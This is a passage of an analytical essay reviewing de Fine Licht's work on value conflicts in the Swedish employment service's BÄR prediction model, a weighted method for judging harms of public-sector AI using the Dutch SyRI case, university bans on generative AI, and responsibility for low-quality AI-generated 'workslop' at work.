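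Herlitz and Sadek propose deliberation followed by a vote. Participants give reasons for and against each option and may change their minds. A vote is needed because discussion can end without agreement and the agency still has to act. De Fine Licht connects this with John Rawls's idea of pure procedural justice, which applies when there is no independent standard for the right result and the result is just because the procedure was fair, as in a fair lottery.

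He then sets six conditions for the procedure, choosing those on which theories of procedural justice overlap most. For BÄR they would mean roughly this:

| Condition | What it requires | At the employment service |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Decisions and their rationales are open to the public | Published agendas, minutes and annual reports |
| Relevance | Participants give reasons that others can accept | Arguments refer to the state's core values, not only to cost |
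| Inclusion | Those affected take part, including excluded groups | Young, older, immigrant and disabled jobseekers, caseworkers, unions and employers |
| Fair cooperation | Participants respect one another and have the means to contribute | Teaching about AI, and support for people unused to this kind of argument |
| Appeal and revision | People can challenge decisions, and new evidence can change them | A reviewer who did not make the original decision |
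| Enforcement | Someone makes sure that the agency follows the other five | An oversight body with audits and consequences |

The published minutes fit awkwardly with his 2020 argument that people speak less freely when the public is watching.

### Applying the framework to BÄR

De Fine Licht first compares the neural network, which was 68 per cent accurate, with a linear model that was 66 per cent accurate. A linear model adds up a weighted score for each factor, so a caseworker can see what raised or lowered the result. He also mentions a third model, which joins a small decision tree to six linear models and was 74 per cent accurate.

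| Option | Accuracy | Above random | Can people follow the calculation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random baseline | 57% | 0 points | Not applicable |
| Linear model | 66% | 9 points | Yes |
| Neural network (BÄR) | 68% | 11 points | No, only LIME's approximation |
| Decision tree with linear models | 74% | 17 points | Yes |

The figures for the three models come from two reports by the agency. Berman treats the figures as comparable because they are based on the same data and assume the same limit on places in the programme. His comparison doesn't include the random baseline. He adds that without the limit, the agency could get higher accuracy without a model by admitting everyone. The percentages therefore measure how well a model allocates a limited number of places, and could change if the government paid for more.

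De Fine Licht also writes that both models did far better than caseworkers, whose accuracy in predicting long-term unemployment was 10 per cent. That figure is not comparable with the models' scores, because random choice would get 57 per cent on the same scale. The 10 per cent is probably the share of long-term unemployed people whom caseworkers identified in advance.

Dominance rules out neither model, since the linear model is easier to explain and the neural network is more accurate. Supervaluationism gives a split result, with de Fine Licht finding the neural network better under every definition of accuracy and the linear model better under every definition of legal justification. At the maximality stage, he suggests that the neural network seems worse once legality and democracy count, because its two-point advantage in accuracy doesn't make up for its opacity. He still calls the decision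 "not clear-cut".

He needed to be cautious there, because saying that two percentage points are too few means weighing accuracy against legality, and the elimination rules are supposed to work without such weighing. He had also argued earlier in the paper that two points could matter a great deal, because the agency makes hundreds of thousands of these decisions a year. At 200,000 decisions, two points would mean 4,000 more correct ones.

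### Does the 74 per cent model settle it?

The same arithmetic favours the 74 per cent model even more strongly. Its six-point lead over the neural network would mean 12,000 more correct decisions, and people can follow its calculation. It is better on both of the values that started the conflict, so dominance seems to rule out the neural network and leave nothing to deliberate about.

De Fine Licht doesn't draw this conclusion, partly because he applies the elimination rules to the neural network and the linear model before he introduces the 74 per cent model. That model comes up in the next step, technical optimisation, where the agency looks for ways to soften the conflict. He doesn't reapply the rules after this step, and requiring that would be a simple improvement to the framework.

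He also leaves the question open, concluding that there could be "compelling reasons" to use the less accurate neural network. One reason is that neural networks have outperformed linear models in other contexts. Another is that the Swedish government directed agencies to adopt AI in 2021, and he wonders whether linear models and simple decision trees strictly count as AI.

The argument from the directive is weak. The directive's Swedish title refers to promoting the public administration's *ability* to use AI, which doesn't amount to telling an agency to choose a worse model. For this programme, the government had asked in 2019 for a statistical tool, and a linear model is one. De Fine Licht also counts "classic rule-based AI" as a kind of AI when he lists what participants in the deliberation should learn about. Even if the directive did require a neural network, that wouldn't make the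 neural network any better for jobseekers.

The argument from potential is better, but it supports more testing rather than keeping BÄR as it is. In its report on the 74 per cent model, the agency looked especially at how long people had been registered as unemployed. Berman points out that BÄR's neural network doesn't take full account of current unemployment, one of the most predictive factors. Some of the 74 per cent model's lead may therefore come from how it uses this information. A neural network that used it equally well might perform as well, but until someone builds one, the agency has to compare the models that exist.

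A stronger reason for doubt is that one model dominates another only if it is no worse in any respect, and these figures cover only overall accuracy and ease of explanation. BÄR is less accurate for some groups, such as young jobseekers. If the 74 per cent model were even less accurate for them, it would not dominate. The agency could check this without a committee by looking at the figures for each group.

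De Fine Licht says that a proper use of the framework might have favoured the 74 per cent model, but that the outcome should depend on deliberation, not on a fixed ranking of values. However, no ranking is needed when one model dominates, because people who care about accuracy and people who care about explanations would choose the same model.

Changing the model would not remove the conflict over fairness. Suppose that 60 of 100 jobseekers in one group will soon find work, and 30 of 100 in another. A tool correctly picks out 80 per cent of those who will find work in each group, and wrongly picks out 20 per cent of the rest. Its error rates are equal, which seems fair. In the first group it labels 56 people "near to the job market" and is right about 48 of them, or 86 per cent. In the second it labels 38 and is right about 24, or 63 per cent. The label is much less reliable for the second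 group, whose members may miss out on help as a result. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved in 2016 that no tool can satisfy all the usual definitions of fairness when groups differ like this, unless its predictions are perfect. De Fine Licht's committee would do better to choose between these definitions than between the neural network and the 74 per cent model.

### The missing procedures and the EU AI Act

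The agency had none of these procedures in place when it deployed BÄR. The committee and the appeal system are proposals, although a summary table in the paper describes them in the past tense, as if the agency had created them. The case therefore shows what an agency would have to do under the framework. De Fine Licht leaves the question of whether the framework works to later research.

He calls the omission understandable because people knew less about governing AI at the time. That excuses some of it, but Swedish law already required agencies to justify decisions about individuals, and in 2002 the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin had published an account of fair procedures for rationing healthcare.

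De Fine Licht thinks regulators might achieve more by prescribing how public bodies should handle conflicts between values than by setting rigid standards that every system must meet simultaneously. He intends this approach to complement the EU AI Act, which came into force in August 2024. An agency would still have to provide transparency where the act requires it, but deliberation would settle how much and in what form when transparency conflicts with accuracy or robustness. The agency would also keep an "ethical audit trail" of the conflicts it found and its reasons for resolving them as it did, which could help show that it had complied with the act.

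BÄR is also a reason to keep firm standards. By de Fine Licht's own account, the neural network with LIME met minimal requirements for transparency, even though LIME's explanations were unstable and could mislead. An agency under pressure to save money could hold a careful discussion and still settle for that minimum. A rule that explanations must reflect the actual calculation would protect jobseekers whatever the outcome of the discussion.

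### Cost, power and who takes part

The procedure de Fine Licht proposes would be expensive. It includes a committee with public hearings and an online consultation, monthly reviews of the cases where caseworkers overrode the system, quarterly analyses of results by group, surveys of jobseekers and continuous training. Efficiency is also one of the state's core values, and money spent on the procedure can't pay for places in the programme. He limits the burden by dividing the work, so that the committee sets policy, department heads turn it into guidelines and caseworkers apply them. A national agency could probably manage this procedure, but a small municipality would need a much simpler one.

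Deliberation also tends to favour people who are good at it. Under the relevance condition, participants are meant to appeal to shared values rather than their own interests, which comes more easily to a lawyer than to someone who has been out of work for two years and needs a place. De Fine Licht recognises this problem and wants support for less practised participants. He also allows a group's testimony about its own experience to change how much weight an argument gets, even if the testimony adds no new argument. However, he doesn't say how to divide the votes, and a few jobseekers on a committee of officials and experts could be outvoted every time, even if they spoke well.

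De Fine Licht admits that it is hard to say who counts as a stakeholder. For public institutions, he proposes a balance between those who use a service, those who pay for it and those who work there. That balance has to be struck before the first meeting, probably by the agency whose system is under discussion. The agency also controls the data and, within its budget, the thresholds. If the committee could choose the model but not the thresholds, jobseekers would have no part in a decision that can determine whether they get a place.

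## Harm and responsibility in agencies, universities and workplaces

Whoever sets the threshold for a programme like Prepare and Match has to judge how bad it is for a jobseeker to miss out, and whether the gains to other people make up for it. In *AI in Public Decision-Making*, De Fine Licht and Folland (2025) give public administrators a method for making such judgements. De Fine Licht has since applied part of this method to office workers who send their colleagues poor AI-generated text. His papers on generative AI in universities raise the related question of whether one institution's choices do any harm at all.

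### What counts as harm

They define harm as a negative effect on a person's well-being and benefit as a positive one. Philosophers disagree about what counts as a negative effect. Some use a counterfactual account, in which an event harms people if they would have been better off without it. Others use a causal account, in which an event harms people if it directly brings about a bad outcome, such as the loss of a home, regardless of what would have happened otherwise.

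These accounts can lead to different conclusions about the same decision. Suppose an AI system withdraws a woman's housing benefit, and a caseworker would have withdrawn it that afternoon anyway. The decision didn't harm her on the counterfactual account, because she is no worse off than she would have been without it, but it did on the causal account, because it caused her to lose the benefit. De Fine Licht and Folland don't choose between the accounts, but they want agencies to measure people's well-being before introducing a system so that they can make counterfactual comparisons later.

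They match each of the three main theories of well-being with an existing questionnaire:

| Theory | What makes a life go well | Questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Good feelings and the absence of bad ones | Positive and Negative Affect Schedule |
| Desire theory | Getting what you want and avoiding what you don't | Satisfaction with Life Scale |
| Objective list theory | Goods such as autonomy, meaningful work and strong relationships, whether or not you want or enjoy them | Questionnaire for Eudaimonic Well-Being |

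The match is good for hedonism but looser for the other two. People can be satisfied with life without getting what they wanted, perhaps because years of unemployment have lowered their expectations. The last questionnaire relies on what people say about themselves, but on an objective list theory, autonomy is good for them whatever they think of it. An agency that relies on these answers could overlook a harm that people have got used to.

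### The five steps and the Dutch example

If a decision harms someone, that is a moral reason against it. The reason is stronger when the harm is severe and weaker when the harm was hard to avoid or would have happened anyway. De Fine Licht and Folland also hold that the reason against causing a harm is stronger than the reason to provide an equally large benefit. Harm may be permissible if the person harmed deserves it, if it prevents a greater harm, or if the person has given informed consent.

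An agency applies these principles in five steps:

1. Identify the harms and benefits, and measure them for different groups.
2. Score each one for its moral weight.
3. Check the system against the conditions for trustworthy AI.
4. Discard inferior options, using the elimination rules from de Fine Licht's work on value conflicts.
5. Settle any remaining conflict between fundamental values through fair deliberation.

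For the second step, officials score severity, inevitability and redundancy from 1 to 5 and combine the scores:

Weight of a harm = severity × (6 − inevitability) × (6 − redundancy)

They calculate a benefit in the same way and then divide it by 1.5.

The worked example combines two Dutch cases. SyRI linked data from several agencies to detect welfare fraud. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that it violated the right to private life. In the childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, and some were ruined financially. De Fine Licht and Folland list the expected benefits as better fraud detection, protection of public money and deterrence, and the harms as invasions of privacy, the targeting of poor areas, stigma, financial ruin, distress and lost trust in government.

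They give the harms hypothetical scores of 5 for severity, 4 for inevitability and 5 for "nonredundancy", and call the result a high ethical concern. But the formula gives 5 × 2 × 1 = 10, out of a possible 125. The mistake is in the scoring key, which gives high inevitability and nonredundancy scores to harms that were avoidable and unique to the system. The formula then subtracts both scores from 6, as if high scores meant the opposite. An official who followed the printed instructions would give the full 125 to a severe harm that nobody could have avoided and that would have happened anyway. A sample table in the same appendix uses the reverse scale, which gives the Dutch harms 5 × 4 × 5 = 100. They clearly intended this scale, and reversing the key would fix the problem.

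Under the third step, an agency may not deploy a system that fails any of the conditions. SyRI failed on fairness, transparency and accountability, so the government would have had to suspend or redesign it however the harms were scored. In the fourth step, de Fine Licht and Folland rule out the original designs because targeted audits or human screening did at least as well without discriminating, but they give no figures. Finally, the affected families, advocacy groups, experts and policymakers would deliberate about the redesigned options.

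One set of scores also covers both cases, although an invasion of privacy and the loss of a family's savings are very different harms. The example is a notorious failure, which makes it an easy test for any method. De Fine Licht and Folland acknowledge that it doesn't validate their method, and they propose pilot studies in agencies.

### Can the weights be justified?

Many people would agree that wrongly taking away a family's income is worse than failing to give another family the same amount. The number 1.5 is harder to defend, because de Fine Licht and Folland adjusted it until the results fitted standard philosophical examples. They advise agencies to refine it further. The number therefore summarises their intuitions about those examples and does not independently support a verdict.

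The number matters only in close cases. Suppose a system's harms weigh 60 and its benefits weigh 80. Dividing the benefits by 1.5 reduces them to about 53, so the harms outweigh them. Dividing by 1.2 leaves about 67, so the system passes. An agency that wanted the system could pick a number that lets it pass, so it should fix the number in advance and report whether a different one would change the result.

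Multiplying the scores causes more problems. There is no basis for treating a harm with a severity of 4 as twice as bad as one with a severity of 2. Even on the corrected scale, a mild harm (2) that is fully avoidable and unique to the system scores 2 × 5 × 5 = 50, while the most severe harm (5) with middling scores on the other two factors scores 5 × 3 × 3 = 45. The formula can therefore rank a nuisance above an eviction, partly because inevitability and redundancy, as de Fine Licht and Folland explain them, both largely concern whether the harm would have occurred without the decision. The formula discounts twice for much the same fact, but has no term for how many people suffer the harm or how likely it is.

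It can also be unclear whether a decision causes a harm or withholds a benefit. Someone who loses housing support is harmed, while a first-time applicant with the same needs who is turned down has arguably just failed to gain something. If the agency divides only the applicant's loss by 1.5, it favours people already in the system over equally poor people outside it. The principles work better as questions for officials to answer in words than as numbers to multiply.

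### Should universities ban generative AI?

In his first paper on this subject, *Integrating Large Language Models into Higher Education* (2023), de Fine Licht argued that universities should involve staff, administrators and students in an open process when making their rules on these models, and then give clear reasons for the result, so that people accept and follow the rules. This applies his earlier advice on perceived legitimacy to universities, and is compatible with either a ban or free use.

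A year later he defended bans. De Fine Licht (2024), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Higher Education*, cites a survey of 116 American research universities, of which 63 per cent encouraged the use of generative AI and 27 per cent discouraged or limited it. He argues that a university is justified in banning student use if staff, students and administrators support the ban after a reasonable process and the university is short of resources. He has four premises:

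1. Universities have strong moral reasons not to compromise students' learning and well-being unnecessarily.
2. They have strong moral reasons not to take part in, or directly contribute to, morally bad processes or outcomes.
3. Allowing students to use generative AI without restrictions unnecessarily compromises their learning and well-being.
4. Allowing students to use it makes universities contribute to morally bad processes and outcomes.

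He concludes that universities have strong moral reasons not to allow student use.

He supports the third premise by pointing out that teachers need far more than ten hours with a tool to teach it well, and overworked staff don't have the time. He adds that students worry about what they are allowed to do, and that a clear ban would end the uncertainty. For the fourth, he cites the energy the models use, the badly paid workers who had to deal with offensive material during training, and the personal data students give up when they use free versions.

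The third premise concerns unrestricted use, so it supports some restrictions but not necessarily a ban. When he discusses energy, de Fine Licht replies that students who know how convenient the tools are won't stick to the approved uses. But they may not stick to a ban either. He expects students to comply better if they have helped to make the decision, but that would be just as true of a rule allowing limited use.

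He answered the objection that graduates will need these skills at work by arguing that universities could wait, since promising technologies such as self-driving cars often disappoint. That answer is less convincing now that some employers expect or require their staff to use generative AI, as he discusses in his 2026 paper on office work.

In *Rethinking the Ethics of GenAI in Higher Education* (2025), he re-examined the moral case he had presented in 2024. He reduces the case for restriction to three lines:

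1. A university has a strong moral reason to adopt a very restrictive policy on student use.
2. If it has a strong moral reason to adopt such a policy, it has a strong pro tanto reason to do so, meaning a reason that counts in favour but that other reasons can outweigh.
3. Therefore, it has a strong pro tanto reason to adopt a very restrictive policy.

He accepts the second line for the sake of argument and disputes the first. On the harm a university causes, he argues that companies will train their models whether or not its students use them. He considers Derek Parfit's example of many torturers who each add an imperceptible amount of pain, which suggests that tiny contributions to a great harm still matter. De Fine Licht answers that one university's effect on climate change is practically zero, even counting small increases in the risk of harm.

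This answer works better for training generative AI than for everyday use, because students consume more energy the more they use it. The emissions from one university's use are tiny on a global scale, but so are the benefits to its students, so the two should be compared with each other. The benefits may well outweigh the emissions, but de Fine Licht doesn't make that calculation. He accepts that student use might affect water consumption, though a ban would save water only if students obeyed it.

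Other critics say that a university shouldn't take part in exploitation even if its participation changes nothing. De Fine Licht replies that the same reasoning would rule out computers and servers, because their production also involves exploited workers and environmental damage. He thinks the argument proves too much, since a university that applied it consistently could hardly function.

However, this reply needs a stronger principle than the one in his second line. A university can have a strong reason to avoid both computers and chatbots, and still reasonably keep the computers because it can't do without them. The comparison leads to an absurd result only if the university must act on every such reason, which is how de Fine Licht states the principle when he compares chatbots with computers. His reply works against critics who forbid all complicity, but not against those who think complicity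 needs a good enough excuse.

### Did he change his mind?

The 2025 article departs from de Fine Licht's 2024 position on several points, although the narrow conclusion of 2024 could still hold. A poor university might still be justified in banning generative AI if its staff and students chose the ban together, since the 2025 article at one point assumes that teachers have the resources to learn the tools. In his blog post summarising the article, *Should Universities Restrict Generative AI?*, de Fine Licht says only that a ban is "often" not the best response.

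In 2024, de Fine Licht thought there were strong moral reasons against student use even at well-resourced universities. In 2025, he argued that the same concerns don't give a university strong reasons for a ban. He had raised the comparison with computers and smartphones in 2024, when discussing exploitation, and replied that difficulty in doing right in one area doesn't easily excuse doing wrong in another. By 2025, the comparison was one of his main arguments. He had also expected a ban to relieve students, but in 2025 he warned that it could drive the most vulnerable to use less secure tools in secret. He describes the 2024 paper as lacking depth on the moral arguments, but doesn't say that he has changed his position.

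Neither paper seems to have received a published reply. The nearest debate is about students' duties. Timothy Aylsworth and Clinton Castro argued in 2024, following Kant, that students owe it to themselves to develop their capacities and so shouldn't have ChatGPT write their humanities papers. Martin Sticker objected that this would absurdly require every student to specialise in the humanities. Aylsworth and Castro defend their view against him in *Using AI, Using Humanity* (2026). De Fine Licht sets such arguments aside because they concern whether students act wrongly, and he is asking about universities. A university could therefore accept everything he says about energy and labour and still discourage students from using chatbots for essays.

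### Why workslop isn't shirking

In *AI Workslop*, de Fine Licht (2026) discusses workslop, AI-generated work that looks adequate but lacks the substance a task needs. Kate Niederhoffer and colleagues, who defined the term in *Harvard Business Review*, wrote that workslop "transfers the effort from creator to receiver" (quoted in Willison, 2025), which can make it seem that the sender was shirking.

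De Fine Licht thinks this conclusion is unsafe. Shirkers by definition hold back effort, but workslop is defined by the quality of the output and the use of AI. A new employee who spends an afternoon prompting and revising a report on a subject she doesn't understand can still produce workslop. Fluent, well-organised text also makes the lack of substance hard for her and her colleagues to spot.

Delegating to AI can also make people feel less responsible for the result. In experiments with die rolls, Nils Köbis and colleagues found that people were much less honest when they could give a machine a vague goal instead of telling it exactly what to do. Similarly, someone who types "summarise these findings" may not feel that she has caused a colleague extra work. De Fine Licht admits that the analogy is partial, because the experiments were about deliberate cheating.

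He takes his figures from a 2026 survey of American desk workers by Alex Liebscher and colleagues. Just over half said they had sent at least some low-quality AI-generated work. About 38 per cent had received some in the past month, and they estimated that dealing with it took them 3.3 hours a month. These are people's own estimates, and the figure for senders doesn't measure how often they sent such work.

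### When is it wrong?

According to de Fine Licht, producing workslop is wrong when it imposes substantial, avoidable and nonredundant burdens that the worker could have prevented without excessive sacrifice. He takes these principles from his work with Folland but does not use the scoring formula. In his example, a worker saves thirty minutes by sending AI output she has barely reviewed, and a colleague loses an hour as a result.

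Suppose Sara sends Omar an AI summary of a customer survey, and he spends an hour tracing two invented figures. The burden is substantial, particularly if Omar is already overworked. It is avoidable, because Sara could have checked the figures in the half-hour she saved. How much of it is nonredundant depends on what she would have sent otherwise. If a summary written by hand in the same hurry would have taken up twenty minutes of Omar's time, the AI added only forty, which is still enough to make sending the AI summary wrong.

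De Fine Licht says the worker can't justify herself by pointing to a net gain in efficiency. His example has no net gain, since the two colleagues together lose half an hour. The case would be harder if Sara saved sixty minutes and Omar lost fifty as a result. If harms count for more than benefits, this may still be wrong, but it would be odd to condemn two colleagues who regularly did each other this favour. He would answer that consent makes the difference, because he allows teams to agree to share rough AI drafts.

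Now suppose their manager demands five reports by the end of the day, rewards staff for quantity and punishes anyone who complains. Sara can't check everything, so sending the summary may be permissible. But the manager could have asked for three reports. De Fine Licht holds that responsibility follows control. Managers control workloads, deadlines, performance measures, training, rules on AI and who has to check the results. Workers control how carefully they check, whether they disclose their use of AI, whether they warn others about problems and sometimes whether they use AI at all. Much of the responsibility for Omar's lost hour therefore moves to the manager.

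De Fine Licht thinks that in rare cases a worker may even be required to produce workslop. This applies only if the workslop prevents a serious harm, such as severe burnout or a major failure in other duties, there is no less harmful option, and it does not expose outsiders to grave risks. For example, Sara might have to produce a workslop summary if it can't be postponed and she needs the afternoon to fix a payroll fault that would leave hundreds of people unpaid.

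Even then, she should normally tell Omar that she hasn't checked it. But once she does, the summary no longer looks adequate, so it isn't clearly workslop. The same is true of drafts that a team has agreed to treat as rough. The claim that workslop can be required is therefore plausible mainly where the worker can't safely be honest about it, and such cases are even rarer than those where an unchecked summary is justified.

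The limits are tighter when people outside the organisation are at risk. A doctor can't justify unreliable patient notes by pointing to her exhaustion, because her patients haven't agreed to bear the risk. The same applies to a lawyer who files unchecked citations to meet a deadline.

### Blame and punishment

A worker can act wrongly without deserving blame, for example because she had too little time or reasonably believed that the work was good enough. Such excuses were already central to de Fine Licht's thesis on responsibility for illness. He also borrows Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the most visible person is blamed for an outcome they only partly controlled. Here that person is the sender, while the manager who set the deadline is overlooked.

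De Fine Licht recommends changing workloads and incentives first, then training and specific feedback. He reserves formal penalties for avoidable harm in high-stakes work and for people who repeatedly and deliberately pass their work on to others for personal gain. Even then, the employer should first deal with its own part in the problem.

He also warns that punishment could make things worse. Liebscher and colleagues found more workslop among people who felt unable to raise problems at work, and punishment would make speaking up feel even riskier. The survey can't establish which came first, since people who send poor work may become afraid to speak up. An employer could find out more by letting some teams refuse impossible deadlines without penalty and comparing the time they spend on corrections with that of other teams.
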